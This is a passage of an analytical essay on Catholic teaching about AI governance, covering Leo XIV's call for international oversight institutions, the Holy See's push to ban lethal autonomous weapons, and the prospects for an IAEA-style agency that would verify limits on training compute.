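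In his fourth point, Leo cited paragraph 161 of the encyclical and said that justice now also depends on access to the benefits of innovation, including medical care and knowledge. He wants those benefits to go especially to people in greatest need. This aim is close to that of the organisation Gallagher proposed in 2023, which would have spread knowledge. An institution that only restrained AI would not achieve this aim.

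Leo then said that people already know many of the ethical principles and now need institutions able to apply them, above all effective international ones. Associated Press wrote that the challenge was to "identify" these institutions, but Leo did not say whether they already exist, and he did not call for new ones. A government could fairly quote him in support of either strengthening an existing UN agency or founding another.

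In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI from companies, governments and other bodies. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half of them, which partly supports Leo's view that the principles are already known. However, no principle appeared in all 84, and the guidelines differed widely on what the principles meant, whom they bound and how to carry them out. For example, two governments can both favour fairness and disagree about whether a hiring model may consider sex to correct an old imbalance. The institutions would have to settle such questions, so they would be making ethical choices as well as applying known principles.

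### Standards, oversight and accountability

Leo said the institutions would need "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability". All of these already exist in other fields, and those examples help in working out what he might mean.

A shared standard would make developers' safety tests easier to compare. Suppose two developers test whether their models could help someone attack a power grid. One gives its model an hour and no tools, and reports a low risk. The other gives its model a week and software for probing networks, and reports a higher risk. The second developer looks more dangerous, perhaps only because it tested more thoroughly. A shared standard would specify the tasks, time and tools, and the score above which a developer must add safeguards.

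The companies know the most about the subject and can afford to send engineers to every drafting meeting, which a ministry in Malawi cannot. If the companies dominate the drafting, the standard may require little more than what they already do. This would conflict with Leo's demand that communities make choices themselves. An institution could pay for experts from poorer countries to attend, but it would need money, which Leo doesn't mention.

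An overseer's independence depends on who appoints and pays her, what she may see and whether she can publish without permission. The Vatican has learned from its own accounts that an auditor is not very independent if the audited body can stop the work. In December 2015 it hired PricewaterhouseCoopers for an external audit, and officials of the Secretariat of State suspended it the following April.

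Outside oversight of the Vatican's controls against money laundering went better. Since 2011 the Holy See has let Moneyval, a Council of Europe body, evaluate them. The evaluators come from other jurisdictions, apply the same international standards to everyone, visit in person and publish what they find. Moneyval cannot fine anybody. It has influence because foreign banks read its reports and may refuse to deal with a place that does badly. An AI body could work similarly if hospitals and governments declined to buy from developers with poor reports. It would have less influence over an army, or over a developer that kept its best model for itself.

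Hurley (2026), in *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures*, thinks it fair to ask whether an institution with critical failures of its own should advise others on regulation, and replies that a close reading of the encyclical shows Leo understands those failures. They came in large part from letting insiders judge insiders, most terribly when bishops dealt privately with accusations of child abuse. A simpler reply is that this history makes the Church a poor candidate to run an oversight body but does not weaken the case for having one, and Leo has not asked to run it.

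For Leo, accountability includes a remedy for any harm, and it is hard to arrange across borders. If a model trained in California causes a hospital in Senegal to give patients the wrong doses, the families may have to sue a company that blames the hospital, in a country whose law they do not know.

Space law offers one answer. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space is liable for the damage it does on the ground, and the victim does not have to prove negligence. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid three million in 1981. On this model, the Senegalese government would take the families' claim to the American government, which could recover the money from the company.

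The comparison is limited because nobody doubted whose satellite it was, whereas a faulty dose might be caused by the model, the hospital's own data or a technician who ignored a warning. Governments also hesitate to press claims against countries they depend on. Even so, the case shows that "appropriate remedies" can have a definite meaning between states and that they do not require a world authority.

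### The requests compared

Only Francis settled the question of legal force, and he left most other questions open.

| Request | Legal force | What it covers | Powers | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher at the UN, September 2023 | Not stated | Scientific and technological information for peaceful uses | Helping countries exchange it | Not stated |
| Francis, peace message for 2024 | Binding treaty | Development and use of AI in all its forms | Enforcement, which international organisations would coordinate | The nations of the world |
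| Leo's message to AI for Good, July 2025 | Not stated | AI in general | Not stated | Not stated |
| *Magnifica Humanitas*, May 2026 | Legal frameworks, with no treaty specified | AI in general, and the arms race in particular | Independent oversight; politics able to slow development | Not stated |
| Leo XIV, 30 October 2026 | Not stated | Decisions about developing and using AI | Examining decisions, hearing challenges, providing remedies | Not stated |

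Leo dropped Francis's word "binding", but he added a concern for people who have been harmed and want redress, so the requests did not simply grow weaker. Even a fully binding treaty could give these people no way to complain, because most treaties create duties between governments.

The column for members has the most gaps, and any way of filling them would be disputed. An institution without the United States or China would miss most of the companies that train the largest models. One that admitted companies as members, as the International Labour Organization admits employers, would have better information but might be lenient with them. If every state had one vote, small countries could outvote the United States and China, which would have to change most, so those two would probably stay out.

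### Is the call too vague to act on?

A Canadian foreign ministry official told to act on Leo's October address could draft a treaty, ask for more money for a UN agency, or arrange for Canada's regulators to meet their counterparts abroad. Any of these would fit Leo's words. It is also unclear from the address whether companies would answer to the new institutions directly or only through their governments. A critic might therefore say that everyone can applaud the address without having to act on it.

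The address is specific enough to rule out some proposals. A board that AI companies appoint and pay would not be independent. A panel of scientists that only publishes reports would provide no remedies. A national regulator might do everything Leo asks within its own borders, but it would not be an international institution. A body that audits developers against an agreed standard and hears complaints from other countries would meet Leo's criteria, even if it could not forbid a company to train a model.

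Leo's defenders can also say that the Church should name the functions and leave the design to politics. John Paul II wrote in 1991, on economic systems, that "the Church has no models to present", since workable ones come from people dealing with concrete problems. This modesty is sensible because bishops have no training in auditing software. If a pope had written a computing threshold into an encyclical, engineers might have made it obsolete within two years, and Catholics would have had to explain which parts of the teaching still applied.

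Scheffer also gives the defenders some support. If the encyclical echoes international law, as he argues, officials can find much of the detail in rules that states have already accepted. This works well for weapons, which are covered by extensive treaties and case law, but less well for training frontier models, because little international law governs how companies develop software.

In paragraph 123, Leo XIV appeals to moral demands that became institutions, and history partly supports him. Leo XIII did not propose an international labour organisation in 1891. Trade unionists, reformers and officials designed one at the Paris peace conference of 1919, and leaving the design to them did no harm. But that was 28 years later, and governments agreed to it partly because a world war and a revolution in Russia had frightened them. Leo XIV thinks the need for AI institutions is perhaps the most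 urgent challenge of all, so he can hardly be content to wait that long.

Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, got results much faster. He had seen thousands of wounded soldiers lying untended after the battle of Solferino in 1859, and in a book published in 1862 he asked for volunteer relief societies in every country and an international agreement to protect them. Twelve states signed the first Geneva Convention in August 1864. Dunant had said what kind of agreement he wanted, and diplomats and lawyers wrote the convention's ten articles.

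States may reject even a detailed proposal. In August 1917 Benedict XV sent the warring governments a peace plan that called for simultaneous disarmament, compulsory arbitration and penalties for any state that refused arbitration. None of the main belligerents adopted it, and the war went on for another 15 months. They understood the plan but did not want it. If Leo is right that states lack the will to support international institutions, they might not adopt a detailed plan from him either.

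The charge of vagueness is therefore fair in one respect. The Church's role may explain why Leo has not designed an institution, but it cannot explain why he has not said whether governments should bind themselves. Francis called for a binding treaty in 2023 without drafting any of its articles. Leo was specific about autonomous weapons in the same address, telling particular states to move towards a ban at a meeting the next month. He may have a tactical reason for saying less about oversight, since governments that would reject a treaty might still discuss standards, but this is a guess. The Canadian official therefore has a fair idea of what the institution should do, but must decide for herself whether to begin with a treaty.

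## Autonomous weapons

The Holy See's proposals on autonomous weapons are more specific than its proposals on AI in general. It has asked governments for a legally binding agreement, told them which weapons to ban, and said what they should do until they agree. It can also help draft the agreement because it is a party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts landmines, blinding lasers and other arms that cause needless suffering or tend to hit civilians. States have discussed autonomous weapons under that treaty since 2014.

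The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, according to Crux's *Vatican official prohibit killer robots now before they become reality* (2018). USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare* explains that a remotely controlled drone is not autonomous, because a human operator flies it and chooses what to hit. A landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, since it explodes under whoever steps on it.

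### Francis at the G7 and Leo's fifth chapter

On 14 June 2024 Francis asked the G7 leaders to reconsider the development of lethal autonomous weapons and ultimately to ban their use. "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," he told them. That August, Balestrero (2024), in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, repeated the sentence to government experts in Geneva, where he represents the Holy See. He asked them for a binding instrument and, in the meantime, an immediate moratorium on developing and using the weapons. Vatican diplomats had already made both requests in 2021, so Francis's speech added papal authority to an existing position.

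In the fifth chapter of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo writes that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable" (paragraph 198). In paragraph 200 he sets three conditions for military AI. First, people must be able to trace responsibility for an attack to human decisions and may not shift the blame onto "the machine". Second, the use of force must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". Third, countries need a shared framework to curb the technological arms race. Cusimano Love (2026), a political scientist who advises the Holy See's mission to the UN, calls these conditions non-negotiable in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*.

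Leo also criticises just war theory as outdated, and some journalists concluded that he had abolished it. Cusimano Love thinks Leo kept a narrow exception for self-defence, such as Ukraine's against Russia. If he had rejected every use of force, he would have had little reason to explain how armies may use AI.

### What the Holy See would ban

The Holy See made the request most precisely in a working paper it submitted to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the main sentence, in which the Holy See calls for a moratorium on developing and using all lethal autonomous weapons, and an explicit ban on any that "target human beings" or "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". A binding treaty would regulate the rest, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra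 prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026).

Earlier statements were less exact. In May 2025 the Holy See Mission (2025) in New York supported a treaty "prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) by 2026", without dividing the weapons into banned and regulated ones. The newer wording is close to what the ICRC has recommended since 2021, which is to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the others. In August 2026 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appealed jointly for a treaty. They called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line" (Silverman, 2026).

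A lawyer would still find two problems in the Holy See's sentence. The first is that most military targets have people in them. A weapon that searches for tanks by their shape and heat targets an object, but one known to hold a crew of three or four. If such a weapon "targets human beings", the ban covers nearly every autonomous weapon except those aimed at missiles, drones and empty equipment. If it does not, an army could still use autonomous weapons to kill soldiers in vehicles.

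The phrase about accidental casualties is also a problem, because it is stricter than the present law of war. Under the principle of proportionality, a commander may launch an attack expected to kill some civilians if the number is not excessive compared with the military advantage. The Holy See's wording does not allow that comparison. Its diplomats may intend this, since they think a machine cannot weigh lives against military advantage, but it makes the proposal harder for armed forces to accept.

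InfoVaticana adds that the paper revives a 2021 Vatican proposal for an international AI organisation, and describes the organisation as a body to supervise the development of these systems. The original proposal was milder. *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (Zengarini, 2021) quotes the Vatican delegate John Putzer asking for the same exchange of peaceful knowledge that Archbishop Gallagher requested at the UN two years later.

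### What meaningful human control requires

Nearly everyone in these talks supports human control, partly because the phrase can be interpreted in many ways. The Holy See gave its fullest explanation of the term in 2021, when Putzer asked for supervision that was "adequate, meaningful, and consistent". He defined supervision as adequate if it is sufficient to uphold ethical principles and the law of war. It is meaningful if a human being guides the research, development and use of a weapon even where no specific rule exists. It is consistent if the weapon can never act against the purpose a human authority has set for it.

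For the second of these, Putzer relied on the Martens Clause, a provision from the 1899 Hague peace conference. It says that people in a war whom no treaty covers are still protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience". Mauri's *The Holy See’s Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* examines the Vatican's whole case in light of this clause. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone can make a weapon illegal, which is a good reason to want a treaty.

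None of this is specific enough to guide an officer in the field. The government experts went into more detail in a draft called the rolling text because they kept revising it. Under the expert group's *Rolling Text* (2025), states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" throughout a weapon's life. They should review its legality before they adopt it, and again after any change that significantly affects how it finds and attacks targets. According to the ICRC (2026), by August 2026 the draft also included a ban on using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. Another paragraph required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

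In practice, the person who launches the weapon would need to know what it will attack, keep it to a limited area and time, and be able to stop it if the situation changes. It is debatable how much of this the draft requires. According to a United Nations transcript of the September session, Türkiye's delegate insisted that "control" creates no new legal standard and does not mean constant direct control at every phase. In 2024, Balestrero welcomed the experts' references to control and judgement but asked them to make the terms clearer.

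A human can formally approve a strike and still have very little control over it. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in the Gaza war often spent about 20 seconds on a target suggested by an AI system before approving a strike. The Israeli army disputed the report and said its analysts had to check each target independently. Software that only suggests targets is not an autonomous weapon, so the ban would not cover it. Leo's conditions in paragraph 200 would still apply, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a target can hardly be exercising self-aware control.

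### The moral argument

The Holy See's reasoning comes down to this:

1. Killing in war requires moral judgement, for example about whether a man is still fighting or whether the danger to bystanders is too great.
2. Moral judgement requires a conscience and the ability to recognise others as people.
3. Machines can only calculate.
4. Somebody must be answerable for every killing, so responsibility has to lead back to a person.
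5. So no machine may choose whom to kill.

The second and third premises are in the November paper, which Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026) quotes at length. Balestrero explained the difference using the distinction Francis had made at the G7 between a choice and a decision. A machine makes a choice by applying criteria to pick an option. A person can also make a decision, which takes account of values and duties as well as outcomes.

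George Orwell described such a decision in an essay about the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell had gone there to shoot at fascists and was entitled to fire, but he didn't, partly because a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature. Nothing in a list of lawful targets would have stopped an autonomous weapon from firing.

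The argument for requiring human judgement first is stronger for weapons than for the refused loan. A bank can reopen an application and pay compensation, so there is a fair case for letting software decide first and having people correct its mistakes. Nobody can correct a mistaken killing, so the human judgement has to come before the shot.

However, soldiers already kill people they have not judged individually. A gunner who shells a hilltop from 20 kilometres away never sees who is there. A defender of autonomous weapons could say that the officer who sends out a drone makes the moral decision, just as the officer who orders the shelling does. The best reply is that the artillery officer chooses a place and a moment and can find out what is there, whereas a drone that searches for six hours may kill someone who was not in the area at launch. This makes autonomy a matter of degree and supports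 tight limits on time and area more clearly than it supports a total ban.

The fourth premise does not depend on what machines lack. The experts' draft includes the principle that humans cannot transfer responsibility to machines, which the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed in its *Statement on Box V* (2026). But a court normally convicts a commander of a war crime only if she meant the harm or knowingly risked it. If a weapon kills a family because of a fault she could not have foreseen, her state may owe compensation, but there may be nobody to punish. Traceable records would at least show investigators whether the fault lay with her orders or the software.

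### Two cases

Suppose a warship has an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles. If its radar detects a missile 6 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, the crew has 20 seconds. Nobody could assess each missile in that time, particularly if ten arrived together. The gun selects and attacks targets without human intervention, which makes it autonomous under the ICRC's definition, but it does not choose to kill anyone, so the first premise hardly applies. The crew can exercise control beforehand by deciding when to switch the gun on and what it may shoot at.

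The Holy See would therefore presumably regulate such a gun rather than ban it, but its clause on accidental casualties could still cause problems. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Wreckage from a missile intercepted over a city can also kill people on the ground. Defenders who know these risks can "expect" accidental casualties, so a literal reading would require them to turn off a system that saves far more people than it harms. The drafters would need to add an exception, or at least a comparison with what would happen without the system. They would also have to exempt it from the moratorium, which does not distinguish between kinds of target.

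An army might send a drone over a wood for two hours, programmed to attack anyone carrying a rifle. The drone may find an enemy soldier, a hunter, or a soldier who is on his way to surrender but still has his gun. The officer who launched it does not know which of them it will find. All the premises apply to this case, and the Holy See would ban the drone outright.

The experts' draft would not clearly do so. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, so an army could argue that it had cleared the wood of civilians and could anticipate the drone's effects well enough. The Holy See would object even if the army were right about the civilians, because a machine would still have chosen whom to kill.

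Many real drones fall between these cases. In Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone, some drones can fly the last few hundred metres on their own to a target the pilot has already picked. These probably pass the Holy See's test because a person has made the decision. But the pilot cannot call the drone back if a child runs into the road, and a software update might let the same drone find its own targets.

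### Could precise machines spare civilians?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not panic or take revenge. It can also wait to be sure of its target, since no soldier dies if the enemy shoots it first. The United States told the expert group in 2018 that autonomous functions could reduce harm to civilians. Some soldiers have shown mercy, as Orwell did, but others have shot prisoners. If a machine killed four civilians where a human unit would have killed ten, the six who survived would have good reason to prefer the machine.

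Archbishop Silvano Tomasi answered this in a text published by Vatican Radio, *Archb. Tomasi* (2014). He warned that good intentions could start a slippery slope and recommended precaution. He also held that autonomous weapons lack the human qualities needed to comply with the law, and that following rules cannot make up for this. His argument would not persuade Arkin, who cares whether civilians survive, regardless of which qualities save them.

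The Holy See made a better argument in its 2026 paper, which said that AI makes war faster and more impersonal and distances those who decide from the suffering they cause. If that makes governments more willing to fight, precision may not reduce total deaths. An army that kills four civilians per attack instead of ten, but attacks three times as often, kills twelve civilians for every ten it killed before. The Holy See also warned that the algorithms of opposing sides might react to each other in unforeseen ways and escalate a conflict before anyone could stop it. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by almost a tenth and then most of the way back up within about half an hour. Stock exchanges can suspend trading, but two armies at a border have no equivalent. Both arguments are plausible, though they rest on predictions about how governments and machines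 will behave.

An army could also keep much of the precision while leaving the decision to a human. A soldier could choose the target, and software that could not start a strike itself could call one off if it detected a child or a red cross. This would be compatible with the Holy See's argument. It would not help when jamming cuts the link or an attack comes too fast, which is when armies most want autonomy.

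A country with fewer soldiers than its invader may object more strongly, since drones that need no pilots could make up the difference. Cusimano Love reads Leo as allowing such a country to defend itself, which makes the objection harder to dismiss. The Holy See could answer that a just cause does not permit every weapon, a principle states already accept for poison gas. But an invader that used gas could expect almost universal condemnation, and a country that gives up autonomous drones does not yet have the protection of a similar taboo.

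### Votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly has held votes on autonomous weapons since 2023, mostly on resolutions that Austria led. The Holy See has no vote there. These are the results in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state:

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
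| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

States passed all three resolutions by large majorities. In the first, they asked the Secretary-General for a report; in the second, they arranged informal talks in New York; and in the third, they called on the experts in Geneva to finish their draft with a view to future negotiations. None of the resolutions would have banned a weapon. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 while opposing a treaty, then voted against in 2025. Russia voted against all three.

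Fewer states support a binding treaty. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. By the middle of the review conference in November, 98 states favoured a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines have been among the most active supporters.

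Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report that ThePrint carried in March 2026. Türkiye told the experts that their work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. India voted against the 2023 resolution and Israel against the one in 2025. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few armies would want to build one. For example, a weapon counts only if a human cannot stop it.

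### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group adopted its final report on 3 September, and the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who followed the conference from Geneva, plainly sympathises with the states that wanted a treaty. He calls the experts' report heavily watered down and describes the same thing happening again at the conference.

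Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. But the convention requires consensus, so any state can block a decision. By Friday the delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", a term that seemed to have no agreed definition, and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning they were considering whether to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By 3.30 the delegates had dropped both, and the states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

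The experts' previous task had been to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", so the states have formally moved from elements to the instrument itself. That is very little progress for 12 years of talks. They have not settled whether the instrument will be binding or what it will contain, and Russia and the United States can each veto any later attempt to decide. Leo had asked these states in October for concrete steps towards a ban, and the Holy See repeated the request in a paper dated 19 November, two days before the conference ended.

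Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to seek them elsewhere. The Conference on Disarmament, also in Geneva, is an unlikely place. The Holy See repeated its call for a moratorium there in February, but Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) notes that the conference's members have struggled with an impasse for years. The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, or willing governments could meet on their own, as they did over landmines. Either way, they could adopt the Holy See's wording almost as it stands, since Russia and the United States would have no veto. But neither country would have to join, and if both stayed out, two of the world's most powerful armies would remain free to build autonomous weapons.

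## An agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency

Since 2023, company executives, UN officials and researchers have proposed a system for AI similar to the one run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Vienna-based agency sends inspectors to check what countries do with their uranium. Russia and the United States have both backed this system since the 1960s, although they blocked a commitment to binding rules on autonomous weapons.

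The Holy See joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, the agency's first year, and accepts its inspections although it has no nuclear industry. It has affirmed its "unwavering support for the work of the IAEA". Gallagher (2024) praised the agency's staff at its annual conference in Vienna for their work on behalf of all 178 member states.

### How the IAEA works

The IAEA's statute gives it the tasks of spreading the benefits of atomic energy and, so far as it can, making sure that nobody uses its help for military purposes. The first task includes training scientists, exchanging information and helping members obtain equipment, with special attention to poorer regions. For example, the agency helps countries open radiotherapy clinics, and it helped nearly eliminate tsetse flies from one region of Senegal by releasing sterilised males.

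The second task is the better known. Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let the agency check all their nuclear material. These checks are called safeguards, and the IAEA's brochure on them describes roughly this sequence:

1. The government declares what nuclear material it has, where the material is and how the facilities that handle it are built.
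2. It then reports changes, such as a shipment of fuel.
3. Inspectors visit and compare the facility's books with the government's reports and with what is actually there. They count and weigh items, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory near Vienna.
4. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container or moved its contents.
5. Inspectors also wipe surfaces for dust, because a few particles can reveal that someone has enriched uranium without declaring it.
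6. Once a year the agency draws a conclusion about each country and reports it to its Board of Governors, on which 35 governments sit.

In 2023 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 190 states. Its inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field. The whole safeguards operation had 848 staff and cost about €190 million.

The IAEA plans inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of missing material at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. Its safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 percent uranium-235). Inspectors have to come more often where the material is closer to usable in a weapon. A country that already had plutonium metal could shape it into weapon parts in seven to ten days, while one starting from low-enriched uranium would need three to twelve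 months.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that a bomb can require less material than these figures, which people often take for the minimum, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. Even the nuclear threshold depends partly on the budget, because adopting the 4-kilogram figure would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often, which it can't afford.

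### Hidden programmes and defiant governments

Until the 1990s, inspectors mostly checked what governments had chosen to declare. In 1991, after the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to build a bomb, partly inside its declared nuclear programme. Iraq's accounts had shown no discrepancies because they left out the secret work.

The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can choose to sign. It lets inspectors enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice, take dust samples elsewhere and ask about research that involves no nuclear material. Participating countries must also report the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. By June 2024 the protocol was in force in 142 states, or three-quarters of those with safeguards agreements.

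If IAEA inspectors find a violation, they report it to the director general, who passes the report to the board. The board tells the country to correct the violation and reports the matter to the UN Security Council. The board can also suspend the agency's help, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions on the whole country, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

A determined government can resist these measures. The agency's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in 1993. Ten years later the country announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. On 19 November 2026, Reuters reported that Iran had refused inspectors access to the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025 (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). The agency had already reported the matter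 to the Security Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

The IAEA has a better record than Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, suggested in 2023 when he argued that its model had already failed and that AI should not follow it. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine do today. This is partly because the United States promised to defend many countries that might otherwise have built them. But inspections also helped. A government that trusts its neighbour's inspection reports has less reason to build a bomb, and in the cases of North Korea and Iran, inspections at least gave other countries warning.

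For an AI agency, the IAEA's exemptions are a bigger problem than its failures. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 kept them, and they accept inspections only at civilian facilities they choose to offer. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in 2024 the agency could conclude only that material in "selected facilities" in these countries had stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow. An AI agency with the same exemptions would inspect countries such as Brazil and Kenya but largely exempt the most capable American and Chinese developers. The IAEA was designed to stop a dangerous technology from spreading, but the people who want an AI version mostly worry about what the leading developers will build next.

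### From a blog post to draft treaties

OpenAI popularised the comparison in May 2023 with *Governance of superintelligence*, which predicted that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a company released them. Companies could adopt such rules voluntarily at first, and governments could follow. The authority would deal with threats to human survival and leave other matters, such as what a chatbot may say, to each country, a division consistent with the Catholic principle of subsidiarity.

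A month later António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He added that only the UN's member states could create it.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, published by Lewis Ho and colleagues in July 2023, described four possible bodies: one to build scientific agreement about the risks, one to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, one to spread access to advanced AI, and one to bring researchers together to work on safety. The IAEA does some of each, but Ho and colleagues doubted that a single AI body should, because the generosity needed to spread a technology conflicts with the suspicion needed to police it.

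Governments have since become more interested. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The same month a candidate to succeed Guterres called for AI rules like those for nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Neither appeal specifies what inspectors would look for. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* warns that AI arms control, like nuclear disarmament, will fail without a way to check on commitments.

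The most detailed proposal so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes on every article. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations (single additions or multiplications), well below what the largest models already use. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 leading chips from 2023 would have to place it under supervision. A technical body would send inspectors, restrict how chips operate where necessary, and monitor some sites around the clock, as the IAEA does. People could keep using existing AI services, and a country could keep its chips running as long as it let others see what they were doing. The drafters expect this to give countries a reason to join.

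Others want to limit AI development without halting it. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how companies develop and release frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

### What inspectors would count

Nearly all these designs start from the hardware because software, unlike uranium, cannot be weighed. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, running together for months in a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town. Chips have some of the qualities that make uranium easy to police. They are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

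*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could track chips from the factory. Companies would document every transfer, as the police do with evidence. Inspectors would visit the chip factories, install cameras and interview employees to check that nobody was making more chips than declared or sending them elsewhere. Inspectors do similar work at uranium enrichment plants.

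Inspectors from an AI agency would need to check what chips are being used for, as well as where they are. Highly enriched uranium has few uses, so a hidden stock of it is alarming in itself, but 10,000 chips could be used to forecast the weather, answer customers' questions or train a model that can help attack a power grid. Companies will not want foreign officials reading their code to check how the chips are used.

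*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. One is a security feature inside the chip, two use separate devices attached to the chips to monitor what passes through them, and three rely on people, such as employees who report violations. Much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not been tested against an adversary trying to fool it. As a warning, the paper cites the chemical weapons treaty, which lets any member demand an inspection of another at short notice, a right no member had ever used.

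### A run of 10²⁶ operations

The closest AI equivalent to a significant quantity is the total number of operations in a training run. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report runs above 10²⁶ operations.

To see what inspectors would be looking for, assume that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 40 per cent of the advertised maximum for Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A day has 86,400 seconds, so in 100 days one chip does

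4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 × 100 ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations.

Dividing 10²⁶ by this gives about 29,000 chips. With cooling and networking equipment, they would draw about 40 megawatts, enough for around 30,000 American homes. The power line would be noticeable, and a satellite could photograph the cooling equipment.

The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ is a hundred times lower. About 290 chips, which would fit in a large room, could reach it in 100 days. That explains why the treaty would require such small clusters to be registered. Sixteen chips would need five years to reach the limit, so a cheat using only one cluster below the registration threshold would be too slow to matter.

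### Ways round a limit on computing power

Plutonium is the same now as it was in 1945, but training methods keep improving. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given performance with a language model had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a limit that caught a dangerous model today would soon miss an equally dangerous one:

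| Years from now | Operations for the same performance | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 450 |

Faster chips would reduce the figures in the last column further. The estimate is uncertain, and some new methods help only in very large runs, so the real decline could be slower. The agency could lower its limit every year, but it would then have many more sites to inspect. Moore's point about plutonium applies even more strongly to AI, because an AI agency would have to halve its threshold every eight months to keep up, and the IAEA does not.

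A developer could also spread the work out. If the law required registration only above 1,000 chips, 30 data centres with 965 chips each could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations without registering. This is difficult because chips constantly exchange results during training, and links between cities are slow. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind trained small models on eight groups of chips that each worked alone for long stretches, which cut communication by a factor of about 500 with no loss of quality. A year later, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a larger model, with ten billion weights, using machines on three continents. Tracking every chip from the factory would help prevent this kind of evasion, because 30 secret sites would still need 29,000 chips.

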